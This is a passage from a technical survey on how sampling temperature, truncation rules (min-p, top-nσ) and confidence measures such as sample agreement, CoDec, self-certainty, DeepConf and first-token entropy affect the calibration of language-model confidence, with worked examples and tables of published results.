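The result also depends on whether the decoder applies the temperature before or after truncation. At T = 2, the four probabilities become 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. Min-p at 0.2 then keeps all four, and the decoder draws the first token 43% of the time. If min-p acts first, it keeps only two tokens, and the decoder draws the first 61% of the time. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), the common libraries Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first. La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits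 of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, truncates first by default.

### Top-nσ and a token set that ignores temperature

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, choose tokens by their logits. They observed that most of the vocabulary has logits that roughly follow a bell curve, while a few relevant tokens lie far above it. In one example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest logit was about ten standard deviations above the average. Their rule keeps token i if

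zᵢ ≥ M − nσ

where M is the highest logit, σ is the standard deviation of all the logits, and n is a constant, usually 1.

Dividing every logit by T also divides M and σ by T. The condition becomes zᵢ/T ≥ M/T − nσ/T, and multiplying both sides by T gives back the original. The rule therefore keeps the same tokens at every temperature. In the four-token example, the other logits lie 0.88, 1.79 and 2.48 below the highest, and σ is 0.94, so n = 1 keeps two tokens. At T = 2, the distances fall to 0.44, 0.90 and 1.24 and σ falls to 0.47, so the rule keeps the same two tokens.

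Min-p with a threshold of 0.2 keeps tokens whose logits are within ln 5 ≈ 1.61 of the highest after the temperature is applied. At T = 2, this distance is 3.22 on the original scale, so the set of kept tokens grows with temperature. Top-nσ instead sets the distance to n times σ, the standard deviation of the logits in each context. At σ = 1.9, which Tang and colleagues call typical, n = 1 keeps tokens with at least 15% of the top token's probability.

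The same proof applies to overconfidence that stretches all logits equally. If post-training doubled every gap between logits, top-nσ would keep the same tokens, whereas top-p and min-p might keep fewer. Top-nσ would still sample from the kept tokens using the stretched logits, so it would choose the top token too often. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule that temperature doesn't affect. This rule is based on steep drops in the sorted logits, because σ depends on the whole vocabulary and can miss a clear break among the leading tokens.

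### Agreement between samples

When confidence is the share of sampled responses that agree, it depends directly on the sampling temperature. Suppose an answer consists of one token with probability q and has a single rival. It then appears in a fraction

q^(1/T) / [q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T)]

of a large number of samples. For q = 0.6 and T = 0.5, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The table includes several default or recommended temperatures that La Rosa lists.

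| Sampling temperature | Answer with probability 60% | Answer with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 (suggested for Mistral's instruct models) | 94% | Above 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 98.8% |
| 0.6 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 66% | 97.5% |
| 0.8 (llama.cpp) | 62% | 94% |
| 1.0 (OpenAI and Anthropic APIs) | 60% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 55% | 75% |

If the model is calibrated at T = 1, sampling at any other temperature makes agreement between answers a biased measure of confidence. Greedy decoding makes agreement useless for this purpose because it produces the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found perfect consistency across greedy runs for every model it tested.

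A lower temperature can also change which answer is most common. Suppose a model words answer A in one way, with probability 40%, and answer B in three ways, with 20% each. At T = 1, B is more likely, with 60%. At T = 0.5, A's weight is 0.4² = 0.16 and B's is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A appears in 57% of samples. Greedy decoding always gives A. Rescaling the logits of fixed answer options can't change which option is most likely, because each option has only one logit.

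Taking too few samples also inflates confidence, even at the right temperature. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common one makes up 69% of five samples on average, 62% of ten and 58% of 25, although it is no more likely to be right than the other. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Calibration error fell as the number rose, with little improvement beyond about ten, while discrimination hardly changed. This inflation probably helps explain their result.

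Averaging over several sampled responses also helps reduce the near certainty that models show after reasoning to a conclusion. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) calls this "tunnel vision" and argues that greedy decoding makes it worse. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning attempts lead to A and 40% to B, and each attempt gives its own answer a final probability of 99%. Averaging A's probability over many attempts gives 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 1% ≈ 60%. This only recovers the model's own distribution over answers, which may itself be miscalibrated, though the paper describes it as restoring calibration. If A is right 40% of the time on such questions, the model is still overconfident by 20 points.

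### Measured effects of temperature

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, on forecasting questions, temperature can change how much samples agree without changing their accuracy. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, and the average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. The accuracy of individual responses stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33% at 2.0 as the model began to produce malformed output. Used as confidence, agreement would have been about 29 points too high on average at 0.2 and slightly too low at 2.0.

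The confidence the model stated in words stayed near 50% throughout. The paper reports an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15 across the sweep, apparently for this stated confidence. It doesn't report calibration error for agreement, and a match between average agreement and accuracy would not prove calibration on individual questions.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing the temperature had little effect on accuracy, the share of a model's sampled answers that are right. In tests of three models on three datasets, at each model's recommended temperature and two others, accuracy was stable on average for each dataset and broadly stable for individual questions. When accuracy changes this little, a large change in agreement is mostly a change in calibration.

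Earlier research on uncertainty in free-form answers often fixed the sampling temperature at 1.0 or 0.5. Lamb and colleagues compared both settings with a temperature fitted to labelled data. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B's greedy answer was right from the entropy over groups of its sampled answers.

| Test | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
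| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The same greedy answers are judged in all three columns, so the gains come from a better uncertainty signal. The fitted temperature also gave better calibration overall than either fixed setting. This is the clearest evidence that choosing the sampling temperature well can improve both properties, though it covers only short factual answers and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

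### Truncation and other decoding rules

Sampling at a high temperature can make a model incoherent, which also distorts agreement. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and the others lost at most 10. In those six, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but wrong answers didn't become more common.

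In such a model, samples disagree partly because some of the text is broken, which is weak evidence of how hard the question is. Truncation removes much of this problem. At temperature 1.3, the best truncation rule brought each fragile model that La Rosa tested with these rules back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. On the robust models at 0.7 and 1.0, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, though 50 questions per task are too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

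La Rosa measured accuracy rather than calibration, and direct evidence seems to be lacking on whether agreement is better calibrated under top-p, min-p or top-nσ. Truncation could improve calibration by removing incoherent responses, or worsen it by removing plausible alternatives and so raising agreement on wrong answers.

*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) studies confidence using the probability of a single response instead of agreement among several. It evaluates this confidence with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a system rejects the least confident ones. A score of 100 means that the system rejects answers in the best possible order, and a negative score means that confidence is misleading. PRR measures discrimination, so it can't show whether the probabilities are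 too high.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average PRR was 31.2 with greedy decoding, 30.8 with temperature sampling and 31.0 with top-p at 0.9. Changing the sampling rule therefore barely affected this kind of confidence, although it can greatly change agreement.

Contrastive search did slightly better than greedy decoding. It penalises candidate tokens whose hidden states resemble those of earlier tokens, which reduces repetition. Over a wider set of tasks, it raised average PRR from 21.0 to 21.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 23.6 to 24.0 for a Llama 3 model and from 30.5 to 31.4 for Zephyr-7B. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition. However, they also picked the best of three penalty strengths for each test, while greedy decoding has no setting to tune, and that alone could account for much of the small difference.

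Some decoding methods change the token probabilities themselves. DoLa, for example, contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to favour factual tokens. On TriviaQA, it made Llama-2-7B-Chat's predictions more concentrated, lowering average token entropy from 0.13 to 0.05. But entropy became a less informative measure of confidence, as its average PRR across all tasks fell from 17.9 to 14.3.

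### Letting temperature depend on entropy

A single sampling temperature is the same for a nearly certain word ending as for an open choice between several words. Entropy-dependent sampling instead sets the temperature at each token from the entropy of the next-token distribution. One version lowers the temperature when entropy is low, so that the decoder rarely samples a wrong token where the context almost determines the right one, and keeps it higher where several continuations are reasonable.

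Suppose a response contains 150 tokens for which the most likely option has a probability of 99%. At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing the most likely option all 150 times is 22%. At 0.3, it is above 99.99%. But using 0.3 everywhere would also raise the probability of the first token in the (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) example to 95%, which removes most of the variety. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 0.06 nats for each nearly certain token and 1.03 nats for the four-token example. A rule that uses a temperature of 0.3 when entropy is below 0.1 nats and 1 when it is above would prevent almost all unlikely draws among the 150 tokens and leave the four-token example unchanged.

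This can make agreement less reliable, because entropy does not measure whether the model's certainty is justified. If a saturated model gives an answer 99% probability but is right only 70% of the time, the rule raises agreement on that answer to almost 100%.

No published work appears to test the calibration of entropy-dependent temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes a related method that uses a confidence signal to adjust the temperature while the model generates samples for a vote. The method outperformed fixed temperatures on reasoning tasks, but this doesn't show that an answer's share of the votes matches its chance of being right.

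An earlier method, *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), comes closer to calibration. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the set of words that top-p keeps at 0.9 should contain the actual next word at least about 90% of the time. The method adjusts the top-p threshold according to entropy, using held-out text to choose thresholds that achieve the intended rate. The paper tested it on Wikipedia text with OPT, a family of models from before the era of chat assistants. The method's guarantee applies to sets of next words, not to confidence in a factual answer.

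### CoDec

*Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) presents CoDec, a decoding method that uses information the token probabilities may not contain. CoDec relies on a confidence estimator called ActCab, which averages the last-layer hidden states over a response and passes the average through a linear classifier. The classifier outputs the probability that the response is correct.

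ActCab is trained on four sampled responses to each question, each labelled right or wrong. The responses are sorted into bins by the confidence of classifiers trained on other parts of the data, and the accuracy in each bin is the training target. RCFT builds its targets in a similar way, but memorisation is less of a problem in ActCab because the classifier that sorts a response has not trained on it.

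CoDec uses the trained classifier to choose each token:

1. The language model proposes its seven most likely next tokens.
2. The decoder runs the model on each candidate and applies the classifier to the resulting hidden state, which gives a confidence c.
3. It picks the token with the highest score, λp + (1 − λ)c, where p is the token's probability and λ is 0.3.
4. When the response is complete, the decoder keeps it only if ActCab rates it above the ordinary greedy response.

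The paper illustrates this with the question of where the Pilgrims first landed. Suppose the model gives "Plymouth" a probability of 0.60 and the right answer, "Provincetown", 0.25, while the classifier gives them confidences of 0.40 and 0.70. Their scores are 0.46 and 0.565, so CoDec picks "Provincetown". However, the classifier learned from averages over whole responses, so its estimates may be less accurate when step 2 applies it to a single token's hidden state.

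The next table compares greedy decoding with CoDec. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, and the other scores are accuracy. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 27.5% → 41.1% | 28.6% → 39.9% | 25.0% → 37.8% |
| Natural Questions | 32.8% → 35.0% | 39.0% → 39.6% | 38.4% → 38.7% |
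| TriviaQA | 68.9% → 69.9% | 76.8% → 75.8% | 73.7% → 74.5% |
| SciQ | 64.8% → 63.9% | 70.5% → 71.1% | 72.6% → 72.5% |

CoDec clearly helped only on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the correct facts behind common misconceptions but often lacked the knowledge needed for SciQ. The score can also rise because TruthfulQA counts refusals as truthful. When they trained the classifier on human-written answers, the share of Llama-3-8B's responses that were truthful rose from 58.6% to 83.8%, but the share that were informative fell from 81.4% to 71.1%. CoDec generated text about 15% more slowly than greedy decoding.

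The paper's calibration results are for ActCab, which the researchers tested on ordinary sampled responses from Llama-2-7B. Its average ECE over five question sets was 0.054, compared with 0.112 for response probabilities after temperature scaling and 0.125 for agreement between ten samples. Its average Brier score was also the best, at 0.172 against 0.210 and 0.216. But on Natural Questions, agreement had the better Brier score (0.163 against 0.179) despite a much higher ECE, which suggests it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones there.

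Liu and colleagues did not measure calibration for the responses that CoDec produces, and ActCab's low ECE may not hold for them. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate favours estimates that happen to be too high. Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance of being right, and the classifier independently rates each at 40% or 60% with equal probability. Each rating is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 55%. CoDec compares seven candidates at every token and then two complete responses, so the classifier could be overconfident about the selected answers even if it is well calibrated on answers that were not selected this way.

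## Choosing which logits to read as confidence

A response has a set of logits for every token, and its measured confidence depends on which of them a developer reads. A response can look confident simply because most of its tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that two tokens in a 40-token answer carry the facts, a name and a year, and the other 38 have a probability of 99% each. If the model gives both factual tokens a probability of 95%, the average token probability is about 99%. If it gives them only 40%, the average is still about 96%.

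Multiplying the probabilities still reflects doubt about the facts but penalises length. The product is 68% for the 38 predictable tokens alone and would be 13% for 200 such tokens, so a long answer gets a low score even if every fact in it is certain.

### Restricting the readout to the allowed answers

Suppose a multiple-choice question has two options, A and B, whose letters together hold 60% of the total probability, and A's logit is 2 higher than B's. Over the whole vocabulary, the probability that the next token is A is 53%, and the probability that it is B is 7%. Renormalising, which means dividing both by their total, gives option confidences of 88% and 12%. The 88% is the probability that the next token is A, given that it is one of the two letters.

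Which number is more useful depends on where the other 40% goes. If it goes to "The", as in "The answer is A", the model has not answered yet, and 53% understates its confidence in A. If it goes to "Neither", renormalising hides real doubt. Renormalising would also give A 88% if the two letters together had only 0.1% of the probability, so recording their total is useful too.

There is more than one way to renormalise the probabilities of labels with several tokens. Suppose a bank sorts messages under "card lost", "card stolen" and "refund". The model gives "card" 30% and "refund" 20% as the first token. After "card", it gives "lost" and "stolen" only 5% each, because "payment" is a much more likely next word. The table shows the resulting confidence in each label.

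| Scoring rule | Card lost | Card stolen | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply token probabilities, then renormalise over labels | 6.5% | 6.5% | 87% |
| Renormalise at each token, then multiply | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average the log-probabilities, then renormalise over labels | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% |

The second row also shows a known distortion of constrained decoding, which blocks every token that cannot continue an allowed label. Sampling this way picks "refund" 40% of the time, although the model gives it 87% of the total probability of the three labels. Greedy constrained decoding never picks "refund", because it takes "card" first and must then complete a label that the model gave a probability of 1.5%.

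### Logits, samples and stated confidence in classification

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares these rules with other confidence measures on five text classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The models were given no examples and did not reason before answering. The table gives averages over nine open-weight models with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters.

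| Confidence measure | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Stated percentage | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on a five-point verbal scale | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about its answer | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Label probability, renormalised over labels | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
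| Label probability, renormalised at each token | 72.3% | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Average log-probability of deciding tokens | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Single letters in place of labels | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Logits separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, but stated confidence was better calibrated. Always forecasting each model's accuracy on each dataset would give a Brier score of 0.20 or less, and none of the measured scores beats that. The logits therefore rank answers well but give probabilities that are too high. Cook and Song expect a fitted temperature to correct this but did not test one.

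The low AUROC for agreement is partly due to the sampling temperature of 0.5. Low temperatures inflate agreement, and with only ten samples many questions probably tied at 100%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have been a fairer test.

The two ways of renormalising gave almost the same results, so distortions as large as the one in the bank example must be rare in these datasets. Constraining the output to JSON, a structured data format, was slightly more harmful, lowering greedy accuracy from 72.3% to 71.5%.

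Averaging log-probabilities lowered ECE, probably because it flattens the distribution. If every label has n tokens, dividing each label's log-probability by n equals applying a temperature of n. The version in the table skips tokens that have no allowed alternative. Cook and Song's rule of scoring only the deciding tokens also removes 88% to 96% of the decoding steps on the three largest label sets.

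Replacing labels with letters requires only one step but lowered accuracy by about 6 points here. The best setup varied by model. Averaging the log-probabilities of the deciding tokens gave Qwen 3.5 9B an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793.

### The first token of an answer

Free-form answers have no list of allowed labels, but the first word often settles which answer the model will give. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measure confidence there. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely tokens at the first position with content, and renormalise their probabilities. If H is the entropy of those probabilities, the first-token confidence is

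φ = 1 − H / ln 100

φ is 1 if one token holds all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. When the probability is split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 and φ is 0.85, so φ is not the probability of being right. To get that probability, a developer must fit a conversion from φ to accuracy on labelled answers.

Gabriel and Wang tested φ on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, with instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers per question and measured how many had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They also asked the models to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows average AUROC.

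| Test | First token | Agreement in meaning | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.695 |

The first token did about as well as agreement or better, using roughly one eleventh of the compute for generation. Its advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and test. Combining the two measures raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so they contain much of the same information.

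φ can be high when the model is split between "New York" and "New Orleans", which share a first word, and low when the model is confident in an answer it could write as either "Shakespeare" or "William Shakespeare". Gabriel and Wang also warn that φ cannot catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and they did not compare it with the probability of the whole answer.

In longer texts, the first few tokens are a less consistent guide. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the merits of student essays, and had another model rate the arguments. For the supporting arguments, the best predictor of the overall rating in one set of essays was the spread of log-probabilities over the first three tokens (correlation 0.32). In the other set, it was the median log-probability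 over the whole response (0.38). Both measures were selected as the best of many, so the true correlations are probably lower.

### Self-certainty

Confidence@k ranks responses by the probability of the answer label, whereas self-certainty uses every token in the response. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it for a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V as

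Self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V pᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item j at position i. This is the average KL divergence of an even spread from the model's predictions. Written in logits, the value at one position is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄ − log V, where z̄ is the average logit. Up to a constant, label smoothing adds the same quantity to the training loss as a penalty.

Self-certainty keeps growing after the softmax probabilities saturate. With two options, raising the logit gap from 5 to 10 barely changes the top probability, but self-certainty rises from 1.8 to 4.3. With a large vocabulary, however, nearly all of the average that defines self-certainty comes from tokens the model would never choose, and their logits need not reflect whether the answer is right.

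Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the one with the highest self-certainty. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for taking the first response with an answer and 63.4% for a majority vote. Self-certainty is therefore informative, but weaker than agreement among responses when answers can be compared.

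They then combined self-certainty with majority voting by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response in place r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p. At p = 0, this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a large p, the top-ranked response determines the result. On MATH, the best setting reached 64.1%. Averaged over four benchmarks and two sample sizes, the gain over majority voting was only 0.4 points, with p chosen on the same tests. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where each response is different and a vote is impossible. It beat greedy decoding there for both models tested.

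Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, was a worse guide with many samples. It gave better scores to long responses and to those that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

### DeepConf and weak passages in reasoning

Kang and colleagues argue that averaging over a response still catches an early mistake, because the mistake lowers confidence in the steps that follow. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, argue that the average can hide it. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by its k most likely tokens:

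Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ

C is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. DeepConf averages C over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. If C is 8 for 1,000 consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token response and 15 for the rest, the overall average is 14.3, but the lowest window average is 11.6. A response's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average of C over its last 2,048 tokens.

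DeepConf keeps only the highest-scoring responses and takes a vote among them, weighted by score. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics with 512 responses per problem, each scored on its last 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Test | One response | Vote of all 512 | Vote of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
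| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Filtering can help a lot, but it backfires when a model is most confident in its wrong solutions, as Fu and colleagues think happened with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. Keeping 90% of the responses was safer but rarely changed much. The main results don't show whether local scores beat the overall average, because Fu and colleagues filtered responses by the local scores but used the average only to weight votes.

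DeepConf can also stop a response early, once a window's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete responses. The stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote, while accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Part of the saving comes from another rule, which stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agrees.

The benefit seems to depend on the model and the number of samples. In the study by Li, Du and colleagues, keeping the most confident tenth of responses helped only the model trained with GRPO. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of a vote among 128 responses, except when keeping 10% left few responses to vote. It attributes the weaker results to the smaller number of responses.

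In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) raises the more serious objection that the score could predict correctness just by tracking response length. A long response has more windows, so its lowest window tends to score lower by chance alone, and long responses are also more often wrong.

Mallappa tested this on 500 mathematics problems, using 16 responses to each from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. AUROC here compares right and wrong responses to the same problem.

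| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter response first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once the effect of length was removed, the score was no better than chance. Mallappa also followed single responses as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500, average confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when the same tokens were shuffled. Shuffling breaks up slow drifts in confidence that averaging over a window doesn't remove, so these drifts explain most of the fall.

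This experiment doesn't refute DeepConf's gains, because those were measured on much larger models and harder problems. Also, 75% of the answered GSM8K responses were shorter than one window, so the method could not measure confidence locally in them. But Fu and colleagues' main comparisons have no baseline that selects short responses, so length may account for some of DeepConf's gains too.

### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

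Reading the answer token itself does not avoid these problems in a reasoning model. The model's confidence in answer a to question x is an average over all the reasoning r it might produce:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

The answer token's probability is only the last factor, P(a | x, r), for the one line of reasoning the model wrote. Yaldiz and colleagues swapped the reasoning and showed that this factor is close to 1 for whatever answer the reasoning leads to.

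In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested the same models on questions about images with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning generally made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even where it improved accuracy. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable with reasoning and often improved.

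Confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer, so length alone does not explain the rise in certainty. *TERMINATOR* (2026) averages token confidence over many responses and finds that it spikes where the final answer first appears in the reasoning, before the final line.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds only a low correlation between accuracy and the confidence of the final answer's tokens. Confidence over the last part of a response correlated better with accuracy than confidence over the first part. This differs from the result for short factual answers, where the first word already commits the model to an answer.

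*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) estimates the sum over reasoning without sampling whole responses. It picks out the reasoning tokens that most affect the answer and adds up the answer's probability over alternatives to them. Suppose one such token is "7" with probability 70% and "8" with probability 30%, and the answer "42" has a probability of 98% after "7" and 5% after "8". The estimated probability of "42" is then 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 5% ≈ 70%. To limit computation, the method considers only alternatives with a probability above 1% and changes one token at a time, so it misses solutions whose reasoning differs from the first step.

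### Models with hidden logits

All these measures except agreement and stated confidence need token probabilities, which commercial providers do not always disclose. Keramati and colleagues could collect them for GPT-4o-mini in 2026. Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that Cook and Song used for comparison, returns a probability for every label instead of token probabilities. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so developers need to check the documentation for the exact model they plan to use.

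Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, worked around hidden logits by asking models to write out a probability for every label. They then estimated a logit for each label as

zᵢ = log pᵢ + c

The constant c does not affect the probabilities, so a developer can apply temperature scaling to the stated numbers in the same way as to probabilities that a provider discloses.

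Applying softmax to stated probabilities without first taking their logarithms gives misleading results. Stated probabilities differ by at most 1, so with two labels the result always lies between 26.9% and 73.1%. With 60 labels, even a stated probability of 100% becomes 4.4%. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were too high, but this mistake lowered them so much that the fitted temperature was 0.31, which raises confidence.

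The next table gives ECE in percentage points before and after scaling the estimated logits. The models are now several generations old.

| Test | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 3.7 → 3.1 | 5.2 → 1.0 | 3.4 → 1.8 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 7.1 → 3.3 | 7.8 → 3.9 | 16.9 → 4.9 |
| Spoken commands, 60 labels | 14.5 → 7.2 | 11.1 → 7.8 | 15.3 → 10.0 |

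Calibration improved in every case, although log loss for Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions rose from 2.11 to 2.30.

The estimated logits only re-express the probabilities the model wrote, so they can differ from the logits it computed internally. Unless told otherwise, the models mostly stated multiples of 0.1, so many questions shared the same confidence, and changing the temperature can't separate identical distributions. A stated probability of zero has no finite logarithm, so it must be replaced with a small positive number. Mixtral's probabilities often did not add up to 1, and on the 60-label test they did only 58% of the time. Applying softmax to the estimated logits makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it can't recover distinctions the model didn't state.
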